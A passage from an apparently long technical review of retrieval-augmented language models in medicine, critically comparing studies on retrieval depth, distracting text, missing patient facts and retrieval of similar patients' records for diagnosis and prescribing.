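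The baselines are also surprisingly high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.8% on MedMCQA without any passages, while the much larger GPT-4 scored 69.9% on that exam in Xiong and colleagues' tests. The small model may have seen some of the questions in training, which would leave little room for retrieval to improve its score. The paper doesn't examine this possibility.

"Small and inconsistent improvements" better describes the results on the seven sets of open-ended questions. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The largest average gain was 1.2 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed. Most of that gain came from 80 BioASQ questions that experts had based on PubMed papers, where the score rose from 21.7 to 27.4. ROUGE-L is a poor guide to safety because an answer with the wrong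 dose can match the reference in every other word.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models are held back mainly by their limited ability to use evidence. Their main experiment can't establish this, because they didn't record whether the five passages contained the evidence. The score would be the same whether the search found nothing useful or the model ignored a useful passage. Their smaller test, which used passages judged relevant, supports the conclusion more directly. Kim and colleagues had medical experts check the retrieved passages.

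### No single best number of passages

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested retrieving 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 and 50 passages on a subset of the questions, using BM25 and the PubMed store. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B did best with 5 passages, at 72.8%, and declined with more. Mistral-7B declined after 3 and had fallen to 51.2% at 25 and above. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more.

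This result shows that no single k is best for every model, even with one store and one search method. Every model received the same search results, so C was the same for all of them at any given k. If C alone determined the best k, the models would all have peaked at the same k. The difference must come from how each model handled the text: its accuracy when the evidence was there (h), its accuracy when it wasn't (m), and how fast these fell as the prompt grew. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are about equally large and their accuracy moved in opposite directions. A hospital that chose k for one model would have to test it again after switching to another.

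The paper recommends five passages as a reasonable default, which is a compromise between models. The test gives no baseline without retrieval for the same subset, so it can't show whether even the best number of passages was better than none. Mistral-7B scored the same with 25 and 50 passages, and the software may have cut off long prompts before the later passages reached the model.

Other studies have found similar peaks. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about public health guidance, and most did best with 3 to 5 passages. Only Llama-3.3-70B was still improving at 10, and only slightly. Unlike in the exam tests of GPT-3.5, a single passage was better than none. The questions asked about specific guidance documents that were in the store.

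Small samples make it easy to choose the wrong number of passages to retrieve. Nguyen, Ruan and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models on Anesthesiology Board-Style Questions*, compared 4, 8 and 12 passages on 46 questions, so one answer changed the score by 2.2 percentage points. They present the chosen settings as a reference for their own experiments and don't claim they are best in general. On 350 questions, retrieval from a standard anaesthesia textbook raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 50.3% to 56.6%.

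None of these tests separates the effect of extra clutter from that of extra evidence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A MapReduce Approach to Effectively Utilize Long Context Information*, separated the two by always including the key document. Accuracy still fell as the number of documents rose from 4 to 16, and the fall was entirely in h. As in the non-medical experiments, documents that resembled the key one did more harm than random ones, and the position of the key document mattered.

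The team tested older models on only 105 questions, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems. The journal version, *Leveraging long context in retrieval augmented language models for medical question answering* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), proposes a remedy called BriefContext, which splits a long set of documents into several short prompts, has the model work on each one, and then combines the results. This takes several calls to the model for each question.

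### Adding solved examples

A prompt can include past cases as solved examples, each with a question and its answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested prompts with 1, 3, 5 and 10 examples. The two large models' scores hardly changed. Llama-3.1-8B's score on multiple-choice questions fell from 82.9% with one example to 10.1% with ten, and the other two small models' scores also fell sharply.

Poor medical reasoning alone can't explain a score of 10.1%, because random guessing among four options would get about 25%. A model that scores well below that is either systematically avoiding the right answer or, far more probably, giving replies that the marking program can't read as a choice. For example, it might add a new question to the list of examples, or answer one of the earlier ones. If Llama's readable answers were as accurate as before, only about one in eight of its replies was readable.

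This is an inference, because the paper doesn't count unreadable replies, but the results on open-ended questions support it. On those questions, Llama's ROUGE-L score rose from 14.3 with one example to 17.2 with three, then dropped to 8.4 with ten. Open-ended questions have no answer letter, so the most likely cause of the drop is that replies no longer addressed the question. Nourbakhsh and colleagues likewise suggest that the long list of examples kept the small models from finding the instruction.

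If a system that retrieves past cases gave a reply that answered no question, a clinician would notice, and a developer could fix the problem by using fewer examples or a clearer prompt. A fluent recommendation copied from the wrong patient's case would be harder to catch, and this test gives no estimate of how often that happens.

### Which models gain

Two studies from 2026 tested each model with and without retrieval, using stored material that was well matched to the questions. Both found larger gains in weaker models.

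*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* tested 14 models on 449 board-style questions, with and without retrieval from 123 guideline and textbook documents. The questions are behind a paywall, so the models are less likely to have learned them in training. All 14 models scored higher with retrieval, and the improvement was statistically significant for nine.

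| Model | Alone | With retrieval | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 57.5 | 32.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6 | 86.0 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 84.9 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 1.2 |

The gains for GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were not significant. Llama's 32.6-point gain is partly misleading because, without retrieval, the model tended to choose answer "A" whatever the question. Retrieval removed this habit, so some of the gain came from fixing how the model answered rather than from new cardiology knowledge. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which scored 82.8% without retrieval and did worse with every store. The two studies used different prompts, questions and stores, but the contrast shows how much the apparent benefit of retrieval depends on the model's score without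 it.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) used newer models and free-text answers in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They wrote 50 questions from the German guideline on mouth cancer and put each to five models, with and without five passages from that guideline. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that were invented or contradicted established knowledge. It was not told which answers had used retrieval.

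| Model | Gain in accuracy score | Answers with a hallucination, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 28% → 4% |

The average gain was 0.64 points. The gains for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant, partly because both models already scored near the top of the scale. Their hallucinations still fell steeply, so an accuracy score alone would have understated the benefit of retrieval. Retrieval also cut the average answer from 484 words to 264, so the higher scores were not simply a reward for longer answers.

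The conditions were close to ideal for retrieval because the same guideline supplied the questions, the reference answers and the passages, and the search returned the right passage in its top five results for 92% of the questions. When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, it scored 4.96 out of 5 for accuracy and produced no hallucinations.

The marking is the study's weak point. Three surgeons also rated the answers, after the team had removed citations that would reveal retrieval, but 98.5% of the time they could still tell which answers had used it. When they re-marked one system that had guideline access, its score rose from 3.80 to 4.78, a larger change than the effect under study. Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge that the automated marker, which agreed closely with the surgeons, may share their bias. The hallucination rates also depend on who does the marking. In an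 earlier round, the surgeons had flagged hallucinations in only 1.3% of the answers Mistral Small gave without retrieval. The overall fall in the hallucination rate from 42% to 4% is good evidence of a large improvement, but the exact figures are less reliable.

A guideline store doesn't always help. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026), retrieval slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a medical model. Sometimes a model refused to answer because the excerpts didn't cover the question. In one case, the question was a textbook one about which cells HIV mainly infects. When the researchers excluded questions where a model said the guidelines lacked the answer, retrieval improved Llama's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones.

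In Li and Zhu's benchmark of English and Chinese biomedical tasks, by contrast, larger models benefited more. Both findings can be right, because a model gains from a passage only if it lacks the fact and can use the text that supplies it. Small models more often lack the fact, but large models are generally better at using the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have met both conditions in the cardiology study, where it started behind GPT-4o and finished ahead.

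### What exam questions leave out

These experiments keep the model, the question and the marking the same and change only the store, the search method or the number of items retrieved, so a repeated difference can be traced to the retrieved text. They can't show how the same system would do with a patient's case, because the writer of an exam question has already selected most of the relevant facts and decided what to ask.

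An exam question about the woman on warfarin would give her usual dose, her latest INR, her kidney function and the new antibiotic. It would leave out most of the irrelevant details in her notes and offer four or five possible answers. In hospital, the system would have to find those facts in her record and give her doctor a dose and a date for the next blood test, without a list of options. Because the exam question supplies her usual dose, a system whose search never found it could still do well in the exam but be useless in hospital.

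Exams also tend to ask about established knowledge, which a strong model has often learned in training. A small gain from retrieval on such questions is therefore weak evidence of how much retrieval helps when the model lacks the knowledge. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) tested models on clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, and gave them published case reports retrieved with BM25.

| Model | No reports | 1 report | 3 reports | 5 reports | The right report |
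|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56.0 | 77.0 | 81.2 | 80.1 | 89.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 51.2 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.6 | 68.5 | 73.4 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

All three models are far stronger than those in Xiong and colleagues' benchmark, yet one report raised their scores by 20 to 22 points. GPT-5.2 gained another 4.2 points with three reports and nothing further with five. Even with five reports, each model scored 9 to 14 points lower than with oracle context (last column), so a better search would still have helped.

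In *Evaluating RAG Configurations for Clinical Information Extraction from EHR Notes* (2026), a model extracted facts such as signs of frailty from the notes of people in aged care. When only one passage was retrieved, any search error meant a missing fact. Retrieving five passages instead of one raised accuracy on frailty by up to 23%, the largest effect of any setting in the study. Retrieving 10, 15 or 20 passages brought no significant further gain.

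## Experiments that add irrelevant text or withhold needed facts

Researchers can mix irrelevant text in with good evidence, or withhold facts the model needs. This lets them separate the effect of extra evidence from the effect of irrelevant text.

### Twenty unrelated documents

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant text on 100 PubMedQA questions, which are answered yes, no or maybe. They searched a store of PubMed abstracts with four methods and kept only the questions for which a language model judged that every method had found enough information to answer. Five open models answered the questions with no retrieval, then with the search results alone, and then with 20 unrelated documents mixed into those results. If each search returned five abstracts, as elsewhere in the study, the prompts with unrelated documents contained 25 documents in total.

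The table gives the number of questions, out of 100, that each model got right when BM25 did the searching.

| Model | No retrieval | Relevant text | Relevant text plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

Relevant abstracts gave Llama-3.1-70B 25 more right answers, but adding unrelated documents then reduced the count by 40. All 20 noisy scores, from five models and four search methods, are lower than the same model's score without retrieval. In the break-even formula, C is close to 1 because the evidence was always in the prompt, so these scores measure h. Since h is below the no-retrieval baseline, the models would have scored lower with retrieval even if the search never failed.

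With only 100 questions, the margin of error on a score near 40 is about 10 points either way. Chance could therefore explain the small losses of the two Qwen models on clean text, but not a fall from 66 to 26.

Guessing among three options would get about 33 questions right, but 16 of the 20 noisy scores are below 33, and the lowest is 23. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models are highly sensitive to irrelevant text, but they do not explain why most of the scores are worse than guessing.

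Chance could account for some of the low scores, though probably not for so many. The marking program may also have been unable to read some of the replies. In the published prompts, the models are told to give clinically detailed responses, with no mention of yes, no or maybe, so the program had to find a verdict in up to 300 tokens of free text. A reply that discussed the documents without reaching a verdict would presumably count as wrong. This problem probably also explains why Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.1% when given ten solved examples. The models may also have answered "maybe" more often when most of the text was irrelevant, which would push scores below chance if "maybe" is the correct answer to few of the 100 questions.

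The clean scores also suggest that some of the apparent poor use of evidence may be due to poor marking. Qwen2.5-72B answered only 35 questions correctly when given relevant abstracts. GPT-3.5, which does much worse than Qwen2.5-72B on medical exams, scored 67.4% on PubMedQA with retrieval in Xiong and colleagues' benchmark.

Length alone also cannot explain Llama-3.1-70B's collapse, because that model did best with 25 or more abstracts when the same team varied the number on multiple-choice questions. The 20 unrelated documents plausibly harmed these models, but the measured size of the harm is unreliable.

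### One random abstract

Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, found much less harm from unrelated text. Their questions came from Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies of a treatment. GPT-4o wrote a question from each review's abstract, with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". One question was whether antiplatelet drugs reduce deaths, compared with placebo, in people whose narrowed arteries cause leg pain when they walk.

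GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 then answered under four conditions: with no added text, with the abstract the question came from, with one randomly chosen abstract, and with the top three results of a PubMed search. The researchers removed the source review from the PubMed results, so any retrieved answer had to come from other papers.

| Text in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
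| Source abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Top three PubMed results | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| One random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

The random abstract lowered each model's score by between 2 and 3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points. The PubMed results raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 19.6 points and GPT-5's by 7.4.

The GPT-5 figures need care, because a footnote explains that Wang and Chen extrapolated them from 500 questions the model had previously got wrong. A preprint of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025), gives the results for such questions. GPT-5 got 79% of them right with the source abstract, 23% with the PubMed results and 10% with a random abstract. The published scores for the first two conditions follow if the text never turned a right answer into a wrong one:

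67.8 + 32.2 × 0.79 = 93.2

67.8 + 32.2 × 0.23 = 75.2

That assumption favors PubMed, whose apparent gain would disappear if its results had turned about 11% of GPT-5's right answers into wrong ones. The same calculation for the random abstract gives 71.0%, not the published 65.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Random abstracts corrected 10% of the wrong answers. An unrelated abstract can't supply the answer, so these corrections probably came from the model simply trying the question again. The PubMed results corrected a further 13% of the wrong answers, which is worth about 4 points of accuracy over the whole set. The published paper's abstract describes the PubMed result as a "23% accuracy gain", but that figure matches the share of wrong answers corrected, not the change in overall accuracy. The footnote covers only GPT-5, but the GPT-4o-mini figures may have a similar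 weakness, because the methods section describes testing the different texts on questions that the baseline had failed.

The scores above 90% are also partly a product of the design. GPT-4o derived the answer key from the same abstract that the models received, and human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's work only 85% of the time. Even so, the source abstract helped both models far more than the PubMed results did. A better search would therefore have improved their answers considerably, as with the case reports in *When Cases Get Rare*.

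### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the amount of unrelated text. A model given one abstract on the wrong subject can ignore it and answer from its built-in knowledge, but a model given 20 unrelated documents along with a few useful ones must first find the useful ones. The random abstract therefore tests m, accuracy without the evidence, while the noisy test measures how much the unrelated documents lower h.

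The models also differ. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used open models from 2024, and the performance of smaller open models has generally dropped more with long prompts than that of GPT-4o and its successors. Their questions are about the finding of a single study, whereas Cochrane questions are about what a whole body of research shows, which a model is more likely to have learned in training.

How the answers were scored may matter just as much. Wang and Chen's prompts required the answer in a fixed field with three permitted values, so the model had to give a readable answer even when the prompt confused it. In the other study, a model could lose a point for the form of its reply.

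No one has tested the same models on the same questions with 0, 1, 5 and 20 unrelated documents and a fixed answer format, which would separate these explanations. The harmless random abstract suggests that 20 of them wouldn't hurt GPT-5's answers and the noisy scores suggest otherwise, but both are weak evidence until someone runs that experiment.

### Irrelevant details about the patient

Irrelevant text can also come from the patient's own description. The notes on the woman taking warfarin might mention that her brother once bled badly on aspirin. The sentence is true and concerns bleeding, but it should not change her dose.

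*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding irrelevant sentences. Some used a word with a clinical meaning in a non-clinical sense, and others mentioned an unrelated health condition. These sentences reduced accuracy by up to 17.9%. Retrieval did not prevent the drop and sometimes lowered accuracy further, so developers can't rely on good reference text to counteract a misleading detail.

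The size of the loss depends on the model. On a self-assessment exam for neurosurgeons, *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports drops of 5.6% to 20.4% for general open models and 1.4% to 6.7% for proprietary ones. Newer work suggests that open models still have the problem. In *EXCISE* (2026), adding a single sentence that brought a wrong option to mind lowered the scores of nine open models by 19 to 32 points, including medical models and models trained to reason.

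*EXCISE* also found that a model can call a sentence irrelevant and still use it as a clue, so asking the model what to ignore is an unreliable defence. Blocking the added sentence returned accuracy almost to its original level, but the researchers already knew which sentence to block. In a real record, nobody has marked the irrelevant sentences, and blocking the sentence that most influences the answer could remove the key clinical finding.

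A passing mention of another patient can have the same effect. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* added such remarks to complex cases to imitate common biases in clinical thinking. One remark was that the reader had recently diagnosed lung cancer in someone with similar symptoms. On that question, the average score of NVLM-D-72B, an open model, fell from 5 to 2.6 out of 5. It missed the right diagnosis, though it did not suggest lung cancer either. Across all the altered cases, scores fell much less, by at most 0.32 points for any model.

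In *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) deleted existing sentences instead of adding new ones. They recruited 36 physician trainees, most of them senior medical students, to work on exam questions and published case challenges. After answering a question, each trainee labelled every sentence about the patient as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. A sentence was highly relevant if losing or altering it would significantly affect the answer. Background information and findings that only helped to rule out another diagnosis counted as low relevance.

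The team discarded the labels of trainees who had answered wrongly. It scored the remaining labels as 1, 0.5 or 0, averaged them for each sentence, and selected for deletion only the sentences that averaged above 0.66. This left 1,300 questions with at least one sentence to delete. The descriptions averaged 21 sentences before any deletions.

| Question set | Trainees | Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
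|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professional medicine | 84.2 → 89.3 | 69.8 → 66.3 | 89.3 → 92.2 | 95.6 → 96.4 |
| Medbullets, licensing-exam style | 65.8 → 76.4 | 40.9 → 44.2 | 62.4 → 67.6 | 74.5 → 84.1 |
| *JAMA* case challenges | 55.2 → 64.5 | 51.4 → 52.8 | 57.9 → 67.9 | 68.5 → 78.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.5 → 59.5 | 18.9 → 21.1 | 16.2 → 27.0 | 16.4 → 41.2 |

Each cell gives percentage accuracy before and after the deletions. The trainees' scores after the deletions are based on only 248 questions, so their improvement is less certain than it looks. For GPT-4o, the paper gives an overall rise from 39.3% to 73.0%, but the first figure is inconsistent with the results for the four sets. Weighting those results by the number of questions in each set gives an initial accuracy of 60.7%, and so a gain of 12.3 points.

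That gain probably overstates what a filter could do in practice, because the people who chose the sentences had already found the right answer. They kept what pointed towards it and dropped much of what pointed elsewhere, so the shortened description partly gave the answer away. A doctor writing a prompt about an undiagnosed patient can't select sentences this way.

Hao and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the sentences itself, which allows a rough check. Deleting what it considered unimportant raised its accuracy by 1.8, 8.6 and 10.4 points on the first three sets, about as much as the trainees' choices did, so the benefit there does not seem to depend on knowing the answer. On MedXpertQA, the trainees' choices added 24.8 points and GPT-4o's own added 8.8, but choices derived from Qwen2.5-72B, which answered only 16.2% of those questions correctly, added 24.6. Since such different selections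 all helped this much, GPT-4o's starting score of 16.4% may have been unusually low.

The deletions also caused GPT-4o to miss between 2.1% and 6.5% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the set, and Qwen-14B to miss between 8.8% and 18.5% of its own. Hao and colleagues interpret these errors as a sign that the models had relied on spurious information. But some may have occurred because the deletions removed useful information. A finding that rules out another diagnosis helps anyone who doesn't yet know the answer, and the labelling rules put many such findings in the low-relevance group.

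### When needed facts are missing

A model should recognise when it lacks a necessary fact, but several results suggest that this is difficult. The correct answer to 1,054 of Wang and Chen's Cochrane questions was "no evidence". Without retrieved text, GPT-5 answered 37% of these questions correctly and GPT-4o-mini answered 17% correctly.

The HIV study shows how much a gap in the guidelines can affect whether retrieval appears to help. Its prompt instructed Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B to say so if the guideline excerpts were insufficient, and then to answer from their own medical judgement. In some replies, the models only said that the excerpts were insufficient. In others, they described what the excerpts covered instead of answering the question.

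When GPT-4o graded the answers, retrieval slightly lowered the scores of both Llama and MedGemma over the whole set. With the questions for which a model reported a gap excluded, retrieval raised Llama's scores on all but the basic questions. It raised MedGemma's scores only on the ten exam-style questions and lowered them on the basic questions and the complex cases.

The analysis of the full set of questions compares the whole system with the no-retrieval baseline. That comparison is the one that matters to a clinic, since patients with questions outside the guidelines still need answers. The analysis of the reduced set comes closer to showing whether good excerpts help once the search has found them, but it is imperfect because it still includes questions where the model failed to notice that its excerpts were useless.

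The difference between the two results suggests a fairly simple fix for developers. When the model's output indicates that the excerpts don't cover the question, the system could resubmit the question without them.

But a model's built-in knowledge can't replace missing facts about the patient. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested what recent models do when such facts are missing. They used 50 synthetic patients covering 49 diseases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence in each record, which made 200 test situations. The models saw a list of possible diseases but weren't told how much evidence was hidden.

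In each situation, the model could diagnose the patient, request more information or defer to a clinician. If it requested information, it chose one question from a list of those whose answers were still hidden. The researchers supplied the answer from the patient's record, and the model then had to diagnose or defer.

| Model | Diagnosed at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked when nothing was hidden |
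|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

The first three columns cover all 200 situations, and the last covers the 50 with complete evidence. In 137 of the 200, the models did not all choose the same action. GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning switched off, while the other two used their providers' default settings, so the comparison may not reflect the models at their best. The comparison also can't show which model's choices were most sensible, because the dataset records the right diagnosis but not whether a careful doctor would have asked or deferred.

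Yang and Wu counted premature mistakes only for Qwen, in a simpler version where it could either diagnose or abstain. With a quarter of the evidence, it diagnosed 21 of the 50 patients. Across the 150 situations with incomplete evidence, it made 93 diagnoses, of which 23 were wrong (15.3% of the situations, or about a quarter of the diagnoses). With complete evidence, 9 of its 44 diagnoses were wrong, or about a fifth. Its diagnoses were only a little less accurate on partial evidence, probably because it abstained on many of the harder cases.

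Letting Qwen request more information did not clearly make it safer. Across all 200 situations, wrong diagnoses fell from 32 to 30, while correct ones fell from 105 to 78. Wrong diagnoses fell only among patients with complete evidence, from 9 to 2, largely because Qwen kept requesting information that didn't exist. Where evidence was missing, the published totals imply that wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28, a difference small enough to be chance.

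The researchers also tested whether Qwen asked for the right evidence. For each of its 105 answerable requests, they compared the item it chose with one picked at random from the same hidden evidence.

| After one more item | Item Qwen chose | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Went on to diagnose | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Diagnosed correctly | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

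Qwen seemed more likely to give a diagnosis instead of deferring when it received the item it had chosen rather than a randomly drawn one, although statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the difference is real. The chosen item did not make the diagnoses more reliable. In 24 of the 105 pairs, the random draw had picked the same item. Among the other 81, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome 16 times, a worse one 16 times and an equivalent one 49 times, if a deferral counts as worse than a right diagnosis but better than a wrong one.

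Qwen was wrong in 5 of the 37 diagnoses it made immediately and in 25 of the 71 it made after receiving the item it had asked for. The latter cases were probably harder, since Qwen had at first judged the evidence insufficient. But it often made a diagnosis after receiving just one more fact, and in about a third of those cases it should not have.

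## Retrieving the records of similar patients

Guidelines usually deal with one disease at a time, and drug trials often exclude people who have several. Textbooks are unlikely to give a dose for the woman on warfarin, with her mix of conditions and her new antibiotic. But a large hospital has probably treated a few patients like her, and its records show what dose they went home on. Experienced doctors draw on their memories of similar patients, and Ou and colleagues built ExpRAG to give language models a substitute for those memories.

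### Matching patients by their codes

ExpRAG, introduced earlier, first matches patients by their coded diagnoses, drugs and procedures. By default, it weights the three types of code equally and keeps the 15 closest matches. It then searches those patients' discharge reports, and the model reads the retrieved passages alongside the current patient's notes. Starting with codes is faster than searching every paragraph of every report, and a reviewer can see which codes produced a match.

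DischargeQA, the test that goes with the system, has 400 questions on discharge instructions, 436 on diagnoses and 444 on drugs, all drawn from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one Boston hospital. The model receives only the parts of the notes that precede the decision. For instructions, it picks one option. For diagnoses and drugs, it must pick every correct item from a list, where the wrong items come from the patient's own hospital record, such as a saline flush used on the ward. The F1 score for these answers runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model picks most of the correct items and few wrong ones.

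| Model, without → with similar patients | Instructions (accuracy) | Diagnoses (F1) | Drugs (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 70.0 → 75.3 | 36.3 → 37.9 | 21.7 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.3 → 91.3 | 50.9 → 52.3 | 52.7 → 64.2 |
| Llama-4-17B | 92.0 → 93.5 | 44.5 → 48.5 | 55.7 → 64.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 90.8 → 95.3 | 41.5 → 52.8 | 28.0 → 35.5 |
| Baichuan-M2 | 86.0 → 87.8 | 52.0 → 55.4 | 44.7 → 54.9 |
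| GPT-3.5 | 73.0 → 79.5 | 49.8 → 50.4 | 23.4 → 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0 → 91.3 | 51.0 → 53.0 | 48.6 → 63.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 81.0 → 84.0 | 48.5 → 54.2 | 57.6 → 67.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3 → 91.5 | 45.9 → 46.2 | 62.2 → 67.8 |

All 27 scores rose, by an average of 3.9 points for instructions, 3.4 for diagnoses and 9.4 for drugs. But even the best model got only 21% of the diagnosis lists and 12% of the drug lists entirely right.

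Much of the gain on drugs did not depend on the codes. When Ou and colleagues found similar patients by comparing text instead, the drug score still rose by an average of 5.9 points. This may be because any patient's discharge report shows that discharge prescriptions list tablets to take home, not saline flushes or drips. That alone would rule out many of the wrong options. The study did not include reports from randomly chosen patients, which would have tested this explanation.

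The code matching also uses information that a doctor would not yet have. Hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left, but ExpRAG uses the patient's own codes to find matches. The model never sees those codes, but patients who share them will often share the diagnosis in question, and their reports name it. Ou and colleagues reply that the correct answers come from the discharge report, not the coded tables, and that they hide the later sections of that report. This keeps the answer out of the patient's own notes, but ExpRAG still uses the codes to select which other patients' reports the model reads.

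The tests with GPT-3.5 give mixed evidence of such a leak. When the search left out diagnosis codes, the diagnosis score fell from 50.4 to 44.6, below the no-retrieval baseline. When the search used only diagnosis codes, the score fell further, to 37.7, although a simple leak should have made that the best setting.

The number of patients made little difference. With GPT-3.5, increasing it from 5 to 25 raised accuracy on instructions from 80.0% to 82.3%, a gain of nine questions out of 400. The diagnosis score stayed between 50.4 and 52.4. The drug score stayed between 35.2 and 37.7 and was lowest at 25 patients. Nobody has published the same comparison for the newer models.

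Some errors occur only with retrieved past cases. GPT-4o categorized ExpRAG's failures and attributed 15% to wrong numbers in the retrieved text, such as "2 weeks" where the answer was "5 days". Baichuan-M1, an older medical model, sometimes confused the current patient with the retrieved ones. More than 5% of its replies were unusable, and its accuracy on instructions fell from 89.8% to 86.3%.

### Predicting prescriptions

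*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used the records of similar patients to predict prescriptions. The model reads a patient's earlier admissions and the diagnoses from the latest one, then names the drug classes the patient should receive. The search matches patients by the words and short phrases their records share. It keeps only unusually close matches, typically fewer than six, and if there are none, the model answers without any.

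The F1 score rose from 14 to 34 for BioGPT, from 23 to 54 for BioMistral, from 9 to 16 for Phi-3 and from 23 to 30 for Flan-T5. All four are small, old models that had not been trained to answer in drug codes. Adding similar patients reduced the share of BioGPT's answers that were not real codes from 84% to 40%. Part of the gain therefore came from showing the model what a valid answer looks like, much as retrieval stopped Llama 3.1 8B from always choosing "A" in the cardiology exam.

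Similar patients are harder to find for rare diseases, which general references also cover least. For patients with diagnoses found in fewer than 100 people in the database, BioMistral scored 27 with or without retrieved cases, while BioGPT improved from 14 to 33 with them.

Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach in *PACE-RAG* because two patients can look alike overall and still need different drugs for the symptom that brought them in. The retrieved records are also full of drugs that most people with the disease take, so a model that reads them tends to repeat the most common prescription, which they call majority bias. In their Parkinson's disease records, 49% of the drugs in TreatRAG's closest match were also prescribed by the patient's own doctor, compared with only 33% across the seven closest matches.

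PACE-RAG first has a language model draft a prescription from the patient's current note and up to three earlier visits. The model then copies one or two specific complaints from the note, such as "weakness in hands", and the system looks for patients with the same complaint. From their records, the model extracts only the drugs that doctors added for that complaint, and returns nothing if the link is unclear. Finally, it revises the draft, keeping current drugs by default, adding one only if the similar cases support it, and removing one only if the note documents a reason, such as a side effect.

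Huh and colleagues tested the system on 767 visits by 64 people with Parkinson's disease at a South Korean hospital, and on 1,094 admissions from MIMIC-IV. The table gives F1 scores with the small open model Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Parkinson's disease | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the last prescription, using no model | 80.1 | 40.6 |
| Patient's notes only | 75.6 | 34.2 |
| Notes and guidelines | 69.7 | 27.5 |
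| Notes and similar patients (TreatRAG) | 74.9 | 41.1 |
| PACE-RAG with random patients | 79.1 | 44.8 |
| PACE-RAG | 80.8 | 47.2 |

PACE-RAG has the best scores, but in Parkinson's disease it beats copying the last prescription by only 0.8 points. It also kept most of its advantage over the notes alone when it was given random patients. Choosing relevant patients added 1.7 points in Parkinson's disease and 2.4 in MIMIC-IV, so most of the improvement must come from the other steps. When Huh and colleagues removed the step that extracts the drugs added for each complaint, scores fell by 1.7 points in Parkinson's disease and 6.4 in MIMIC-IV. Removing the rule about keeping current drugs barely changed the scores (80.7 and 47.5), so that rule does not explain the improvement.

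At the Parkinson's clinic, the full PACE-RAG system still mostly repeated the patient's last prescription and missed nearly every change, the decisions where a doctor would most want help. It kept 99.9% of the drugs that doctors continued, but identified 1.4% of the drugs they stopped and 0.9% of those they added. TreatRAG identified 3.5% and 15.8%, respectively. For patients with no recent prescriptions to copy, PACE-RAG scored 2.7 and TreatRAG scored 35.6.

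Three Parkinson's specialists compared answers from PACE-RAG and TreatRAG without knowing which system had produced which. Overall, they preferred PACE-RAG 43% of the time and TreatRAG 31%, with the rest tied. The comparison covered only 30 cases, so it is weak evidence that PACE-RAG's answers are better.

### Past cases as an aid to diagnosis

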